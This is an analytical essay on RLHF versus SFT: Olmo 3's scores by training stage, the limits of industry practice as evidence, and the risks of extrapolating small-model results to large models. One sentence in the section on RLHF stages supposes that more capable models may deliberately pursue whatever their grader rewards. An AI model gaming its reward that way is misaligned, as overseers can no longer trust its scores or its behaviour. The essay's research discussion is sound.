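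Ai2 publishes its models' scores after every training stage. It released the Olmo 3 family on 20 November 2025 and added Olmo 3.1 on 12 December, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement. The difference between the two versions of the 32B reasoning model is the length of the final stage, which went from 750 steps of reinforcement learning to 2,300.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning (3.0) | After longer reinforcement learning (3.1) |
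|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
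| Average of all 17 tests | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

SFT had already produced a strong model, and each later stage raised the average by 2 or 3 points. About 80% of the improvement from the longer run came from following precise instructions and from safety. The training prompts for instruction following used the same kinds of constraint as IFEval, along with others from a training set made for IFBench. Both tests are therefore close to what the model had practised, and much of the gain may have little to do with generalisation.

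The conversation scores are the most relevant to RLHF, because AlpacaEval scores answers by whether a judge prefers them. DPO raised the score by 9.5 points, and reinforcement learning, mostly with verifiable rewards, then returned it to its post-SFT level. An AI judge scored some of the training conversations, but apparently either it scored too few or its preferences differed from those of AlpacaEval's judge. A developer who wants answers to be both precise and likeable can't assume that more reinforcement learning will achieve both.

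Ai2 also found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT. On the 7B model, DPO raised the average score from 62.2 to 64.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.1. The total gain of about 5 points is larger than the 32B model's gain of 3.7 points in version 3.0 but smaller than its gain of 6.6 points in version 3.1. Which size appears to benefit more depends on how long the larger model trains.

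The table doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved with better demonstrations. The closest control is Ai2's finding that more SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning did harm, but that tested only one source of demonstrations. Other sources can make a big difference. In an earlier experiment, Ai2 started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 demonstrations of following precise instructions. The model's IFEval score rose from 36 to 70, and its MMLU score rose from 52 to 64. These gains are much larger than those from the later stages of Olmo 3, though the experiment used a weaker model with more room to improve.

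Olmo's post-training used almost no human comparisons. The reasoning model's preference pairs were made by treating a larger Qwen model's response as better than a smaller one's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how Ai2 added pairs judged by GPT models for the conversational version. So although the Olmo results are good evidence that training after SFT helps, they are only weak evidence about human feedback.

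### Does industry practice show that RLHF generalises better?

The companies with the best models and the most data all use RLHF, which suggests that it has some benefit but doesn't prove that it generalises better. Reinforcement learning is expensive, and a developer is unlikely to keep paying for a stage that does nothing. For Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model, for example, Ai2 used 20 machines with high-end graphics chips to generate answers and another 8 to train on them.

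Companies' use of RLHF is only weak evidence that it generalises better than SFT, because they could have other reasons to use it. It may improve tone, reduce harmful answers, make use of cheap labels or raise scores on the kinds of prompt that customers already send. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that RLHF generalises better, and that companies would use it with a probability of 95% if it does and 80% if it doesn't. Learning that companies use RLHF should raise that person's estimate from 50% to only about 54%.

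Companies have a particularly strong motive to use RLHF because users rate and compare chatbots on everyday questions. Training a model to produce answers people prefer should improve its ratings, even if the skill doesn't extend to unusual tasks. OpenAI even trained GPT-4o on users' ratings, with poor results.

Convenience also affects which method developers choose. Hou and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity among open-source developers to its simplicity and stability, and describe PPO as harder to train and more resource-intensive. They also cite work that found significant advantages for PPO. If developers choose DPO over PPO for convenience, their choices don't reliably show which method works best.

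Habit and existing infrastructure probably partly influence developers' choices, though the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek adapted the training pipeline of its previous model for V4 and kept most of its reinforcement-learning settings close to those in earlier work. Ai2 found reinforcement-learning experiments too slow and expensive to test every choice of data and algorithm. But Meta and DeepSeek have also been willing to change their methods. Meta's researchers adopted RLHF although many of them had preferred demonstrations, and DeepSeek replaced a whole stage of reinforcement learning when it found a method it liked better.

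The companies also don't provide independent evidence, because they read each other's reports and many train on the outputs of each other's models. Olmo 3's reasoning demonstrations came largely from QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, and DeepSeek-R1. Ai2 attributes the greater knowledge of Qwen's smaller models mainly to distillation from Qwen's largest one. If ten developers follow one influential recipe, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be.

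Taken at face value, the argument would now also count against RLHF in its original form, because DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model, Ai2 trains a strong reasoning model with almost no human comparisons, and two leading Chinese developers finish with distillation. The recent recipes all have models learn from their own answers at some stage, and all use something other than demonstrations to judge which answers are better.

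The InstructGPT project did not compare RLHF with SFT while spending equally on comparisons and demonstrations. The companies with the largest models are best placed to run that test, but they publish little about their methods. Anthropic, for example, has not disclosed the training methods or size of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If any of these companies has run the test, outsiders don't know the result.

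## How far can a small-model result justify practice with very large models?

Most controlled comparisons of RLHF and SFT used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, while leading developers train models with hundreds of billions or more. Few researchers outside those companies can run the same experiments at full size. Small experiments can still support conclusions about large models, but they support some conclusions better than others.

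### Four conclusions a small experiment might support

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change in training as

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi].$$

Here $a$ is the change, such as adding RLHF, and $y$ is the outcome, such as a win rate. The recipe $\psi$ covers everything else about how the developer makes the model, including its size and data. An experiment on a small model estimates $\tau$ for that model's recipe, but the developer needs $\tau$ for a large model's recipe.

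| Conclusion | Example | What must hold in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| An effect exists | RLHF can beat SFT on unfamiliar inputs | The conditions that produce the effect, such as a reward model that does better than chance |
| Its direction | RLHF usually beats SFT on unfamiliar inputs | The same conditions, and nothing that changes with size outweighs the effect |
| Its size | RLHF adds 10 points to the win rate | The effect stays constant or follows a known law, and the tests leave similar room for improvement |
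| Its mechanism | RLHF helps because judging is easier than writing | Training works through the same steps, and no important new ones appear |

A small experiment is sometimes enough to refute a general claim. Lin, Sang and colleagues got 7B and 8B models to follow changed rules after SFT alone. This refuted the claim that SFT can only memorise, whatever happens in larger models. It doesn't establish whether SFT would do the same for a model with a trillion parameters.

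A mechanism found in small models can also operate in very large ones even if the size of its effect changes. If RLHF works by selecting among a model's answers, and a larger model's answers vary half as much in quality, the same mechanism will produce about half the gain.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they use rats to find out whether a substance causes cancer in people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls one part of this problem the extrapolator's circle. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, researchers seem to need to know how the substance affects people before they can know that rats are a good guide, but if they already knew how it affects people, they wouldn't need the rats.

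König and colleagues point out that experiments on small models can't establish by themselves that their results hold at larger sizes. A result from a 7B model may therefore not hold for a model with a trillion parameters, and someone has to test it on a larger model to find out.

One response is to assume that a small-model result carries over to very large models unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because they then know of the fewest differences between the models.

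Steel proposes comparing the mechanism in the two populations only at the stages where they are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, which cause liver cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically test them on people, but they could compare how rats, mice and humans break them down, partly by using human cells in the laboratory. Mice were very good at making the poison harmless at a late stage of this process, while rats and humans were not. The researchers therefore concluded that rats were the better guide, without having to trace the whole process in people.

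It is best to compare a late stage that every effect has to pass through, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that some philosophers doubt whether even the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. He also argues that the method works better for explaining an observed effect than for predicting the effect of something nobody has tried. Before anyone has tried it, the later stages haven't happened in the target, so there may be nothing to compare.

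### Comparing the stages of RLHF

In RLHF, larger models are especially likely to differ from small ones in how much their answers vary in quality and in how well the reward model can tell those answers apart.

A short calculation shows how much these matter. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true quality of a model's answers to a prompt, and $\rho$ the correlation between true quality and the reward model's scores. If both are normally distributed, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises average quality by

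$$\text{gain} \approx 1.77\,\rho\,\sigma.$$

With invented values of $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.6$ for a small model, the gain is 1.06. If a large model has $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.4$, the gain is 0.35, a third as large.

A developer can estimate both quantities without any reinforcement learning by sampling answers from the large SFT model, having people rate them and comparing the ratings with the reward model's scores. This gives the partial knowledge of the target that Steel's method requires. But it covers only the stages before the policy changes, so it would miss a difference that arises during reinforcement learning. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, best-of-16 did better than RLHF at summarising and worse at following instructions, so the later stages matter.

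Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ. A relevant quantity, such as the accuracy of the reward model, may have different values in the two populations. The same quantity may have a stronger effect in one than in the other. Or one population may have a causal pathway that the other lacks.

Adjusting a small-model result for differences in particular variables works only if the small and large models are alike in other respects, and Hou and colleagues' results suggest that they often won't be. With a 9B policy and four sampled answers per prompt, replacing a 9B reward model with a 32B one raised the gain from RLHF by 1.6 points. With 16 answers per prompt, the same replacement raised it by only 0.9 points. Since the benefit of a larger reward model varied this much for a single policy, a developer can't assume that it stays the same for a policy 20 times as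 large.

Reward-seeking may emerge only in more capable models. A model that can't work out what its grader rewards can't learn to pursue it deliberately, so an experiment on such a model would not reveal the problem.

### Does a 7B result explain why chatbots succeeded?

Kirk and colleagues suggest that their 7B result "potentially explains" why people have found RLHF models much better in practice. In their tests, RLHF's advantage was clearest on the most unfamiliar instructions. They argue that chatbot users often make requests unlike those in the training data, and that RLHF models still perform well on them.

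This is an attempt to explain something people have already observed, which is the kind of extrapolation Khosrowi considers more promising. But it requires ruling out other causes. For example, people exposed to aflatoxins often had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Similarly, RLHF models may be popular because they answer ordinary requests better, write longer answers or have a more pleasant tone, even if they generalise no better than SFT models.

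The argument also depends on how unfamiliar users' requests are to the model, which the study didn't measure. InstructGPT is one of the two projects Kirk and colleagues cite as evidence of RLHF's success. Its main test and its RLHF training both used customers' prompts, so RLHF could win that test without generalising far.

The models also differ from deployed ones in several other ways:

| Feature | The 7B instruction models | Large deployed or research models |
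|---|---|---|
| Base ability | LLaMA 7B, from 2023 | InstructGPT started from a 175B model, and newer models are far more capable |
| Demonstrations | 10,000 answers written by an RLHF model | Mostly written by people for InstructGPT, often by strong models now |
| Reward model | Based on LLaMA 7B | 6B for InstructGPT, up to 52B at Anthropic in 2022 |
| Rounds of human feedback | One | Roughly weekly at Anthropic, five rounds for Llama 2 |
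| Training prompts | Instructions generated by a language model | Tens of thousands of customers' prompts for InstructGPT |
| Unfamiliar inputs in the test | Generated tasks with several steps, answerable in under 100 words | Whatever users ask, much of it similar to earlier requests |

Some of these differences favour RLHF and others favour SFT. More rounds of feedback should help RLHF, and Bai and colleagues found that they did. Broader training prompts leave fewer requests unfamiliar, so any advantage RLHF has in generalisation would show up less. Better demonstrations should help SFT. A stronger base model may leave less room for improvement, but it also produces better answers for RLHF to reinforce.

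In the aflatoxin research, one measure of DNA damage was lower in rats than in human cells, so Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a minimum for people. The 7B result can't be treated as a minimum for very large models, because some of the differences between them and the 7B model would shrink the effect.

Kirk and colleagues also used a substitute for human preference, relying mostly on GPT-4's judgments. In their small human check on news summaries, RLHF had no advantage over SFT. König and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from model size, because making an experiment larger does not correct a wrong measure.

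The 7B experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that RLHF can have an advantage on unfamiliar instructions. It is weak evidence that large chatbots have the same advantage, and even weaker evidence that this advantage is why people like them.

The smallest models in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, which used OPT models from 125M to 6.7B parameters, are a poor starting point for a trend. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies reproducible ways in which standard PPO fails in models of 70M to 500M parameters. It notes that developers have mostly used RLHF on models of 1.3B to 175B, and that researchers have applied techniques for stabilising training to tiny models without testing them enough at that size. An improvement from 125M to 6.7B may therefore show only that PPO had begun to work properly. A failure of PPO in a tiny model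 also isn't good evidence against using it in a large one.

### Why a change of sign is worse than a change of size

RLHF lowered the test scores of small models but could raise those of large ones, so Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that work on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models".

Suppose RLHF improves a small model by 15 points and a large one by 5. A developer who extrapolates from the small model will expect too much but will still be right to use RLHF if 5 points are worth the cost. Now suppose RLHF makes the small model 5 points worse and the large one 5 points better. A developer who relies on the small experiment will wrongly reject RLHF, and repeating the experiment would only make them more confident in that choice.

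When an effect changes sign as models grow, the small-model result can't even serve as a minimum or maximum for the large one. Averaging over model sizes doesn't help, because effects of −5, 0 and 5 points average to zero, which could lead a researcher to conclude that RLHF makes no difference.

A change in the size of an effect may also come from how researchers express it. Larger models can gain fewer percentage points than smaller ones while removing a larger share of their errors. A change of sign is harder to attribute to the choice of measure. If RLHF scores below SFT in one model and above it in another, that holds whether researchers report accuracy, error rates or any other rescaling of the same scores.

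### A deliberately bad forecast

Hou and colleagues' results show how easily a forecast can go wrong. With a 32B reward model, the gain from RLHF was 4.4 points for the 9B policy and 1.9 points for the 200B policy. A straight line through these two points, with size on a logarithmic scale, is

$$\text{gain}(N) = 4.4 - 1.86 \log_{10}\frac{N}{9},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size costs 1.86 points, so the gain reaches zero at about 2.1 trillion parameters. At 21 trillion, RLHF would make the model 1.9 points worse. Someone could present this as a scaling law showing that RLHF is about to become useless, but the forecast is worthless.

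A straight line fits any two points, so two points can't show whether the relationship is linear. A power law through the same points gives a gain of 1.0 point at 2.1 trillion parameters and never reaches zero. The straight line, extended to smaller models, predicts a gain of almost 8 points for a 125M model, on questions that such a model can barely answer.

The forecast is also extremely sensitive to small errors:

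| Gain at 9B | Gain at 200B | Size at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 trillion |
| 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 trillion |
| 3.9 | 2.4 | 29 trillion |

Errors of half a point are quite likely. If a model scores about 50% on three tests of 500 questions each, its average score alone has a standard error of 1.3 points.

The forecast would be unreliable even if the measurements were exact, because the reward model stayed the same size while the policy grew. The reward model was more than three times as large as the 9B policy but less than a sixth as large as the 200B policy. A policy with 2.1 trillion parameters would be 66 times as large as the reward model, and no sensible developer would train it that way. Gains also shrank with Hou and colleagues' 200B reward model, so a larger reward model might not remove the trend, but the line can't be used to predict what would happen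 if both models grew together.

The tests also limit the measured gain. As models approach a perfect score on a fixed test, the gain from any training method must approach zero. A harder test might show a large gain for the same model.

### When small models did and did not predict larger ones

Small models have been useful for predicting some aspects of how large models train. König and colleagues cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67B model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But most such successes are predictions of pretraining loss, which falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Predictions often fail when the developer changes the training recipe, for example by using a different mixture of data. Developers also can't use small models to learn about an ability that appears only above a certain size.

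In reinforcement learning, the clearest success at predicting a large model's behavior from smaller ones used verifiable rewards. Tan and colleagues fitted a formula for learning efficiency to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B, and it closely predicted the efficiency of the 72B model, which they had left out of the fit. The same kind of formula also fitted Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, although the levels differed. The 70B Llama model reached about 50% on held-out problems and the 72B Qwen model about 59%.

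This is good evidence that some trends in reinforcement learning continue as models get larger. But 72B is only 2.25 times 32B, and the prediction was about mathematics problems like those used in training. Tan and colleagues also didn't compare reinforcement learning with SFT, so they didn't predict the margin between the two.

Small-model results carried over only partly in one test of data selection for SFT. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) took seven selections of training data from a search with a 1.5B model and tried them on a 7B model. The two that scored highest at 1.5B were also the top two at 7B, but in reverse order, and the third-best fell to fifth. Another selection trailed the best by 6 points at 1.5B but by only 0.2 points at 7B. The small model was useful for making a shortlist, but it gave a poor estimate of how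 much each choice mattered.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found an apparently complete failure to transfer. Li trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, while DPO and the related method SimPO used pairs of the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning, which Li ran only on the two smallest models, used verifiable rewards. None of the methods used human preferences.

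| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO trailed SFT by 15.7 points at 1.5B and led it by 9.4 points at 7B. Judging by the three smaller models, SFT was a better choice than DPO or SimPO, but it was the worst of the three at 7B. Li attributes the change in ranking to model size. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but LoRA made little difference when Li tried it at 3B.

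However, much of the reversal came from the format of the answers, because these scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected form. At 3B, the starting model scored 10.7% by this standard but 62.9% when the scoring program looked for the answer more flexibly. At 7B, flexible scoring would lower SimPO's score to about 80.9% and raise SFT's to about 80.3%, reducing SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6. SFT's large advantage at 1.5B would still disappear at 7B, leaving the methods roughly equal.

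Li also directly compared reinforcement learning with SFT, but only at two model sizes. Reinforcement learning scored 1.5 points lower than SFT at 0.5B and 3.6 points higher at 1.5B. The deficit at 0.5B is small enough to be chance. Li attributes the improvement to the 1.5B model solving enough problems for reinforcement learning to build on. If that is right, the advantage depends on whether the model can already solve some of the problems, and would not necessarily keep growing with size.

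These cases suggest that small-model results predict larger models' results best when researchers fit a trend over several sizes and measure the same quantity the same way at each size. Predictions are less reliable when researchers use a few small models to choose the best of several methods. None of these cases included a test of whether RLHF's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar inputs carries over to larger models.

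### An experiment that would justify the inference

A good experiment would start with base models of several sizes from one family, trained on the same data. For example, a developer with models of 1B, 4B, 16B, 64B and 256B parameters would compare SFT with RLHF on the first four and use the results to predict what happens at 256B.

At each model size, both methods would get the same prompts, the same number of paid hours of human work, and the same compute. Skilled writers would spend all those hours on demonstrations for the SFT model, but split them between demonstrations and comparisons for the RLHF model. Since SFT needs less compute, the developer could use the rest to tune it, or to sample several answers to each prompt and train on the best. If a reward model chooses those answers, that should count as a third method, because it uses preference data.

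The developer should tune SFT and RLHF separately at every model size. In experiments with games, Zheng and colleagues found that the best batch size and learning rate changed predictably with compute, so settings copied from a small model may handicap a large one. If full tuning is too expensive, cheaper methods may still give reliable rankings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that dataset rankings from small models carry over more reliably to larger, well-tuned models when the small ones are trained with very low learning rates. Nobody seems to have shown that this also works for comparing SFT with RLHF.

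Another useful experiment would be to run RLHF both with a reward model of fixed size and with one that grows with the policy, to show whether a shrinking advantage comes from the policy's size or from a reward model that is too weak for it. Each version needs several training runs, because scores can vary a lot by chance. Two of Li's DPO runs at 3B differed only in their random seed and scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

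People who don't know which model wrote which answer would then compare the SFT and RLHF models' answers directly, with enough time to check facts. They would judge answers to familiar prompts and to several sets of increasingly unfamiliar ones, and the analysis would account for answer length. Direct comparisons avoid the false trends that can appear when models are always compared with the same fixed model. For each model size and set of prompts, about 670 comparisons would make a 5-point difference between two win rates equal to two standard errors.

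Before training the 256B model, the developer would publish its prediction. Suppose RLHF wins 62%, 65%, 68% and 71% of comparisons on unfamiliar prompts at the four smaller sizes. Extending a straight line through the log-odds of these win rates gives a prediction of 74% at 256B, with a range of about 70% to 77% from sampling error. If the advantage doesn't depend on size, the best prediction is 67%.

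A company that already has the base models can probably afford such an experiment. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, but newer developers may spend a larger share on reinforcement learning. The extrapolator's circle is therefore mainly a problem for outsiders, since a large developer can test its own models directly.

The developer would still benefit from making a prediction first. A win rate of 74% at 256B would support using the same trend to predict the next size up. A win rate of 67% would count against the claim that RLHF's advantage grows with size, though RLHF would still be the better method at 256B.
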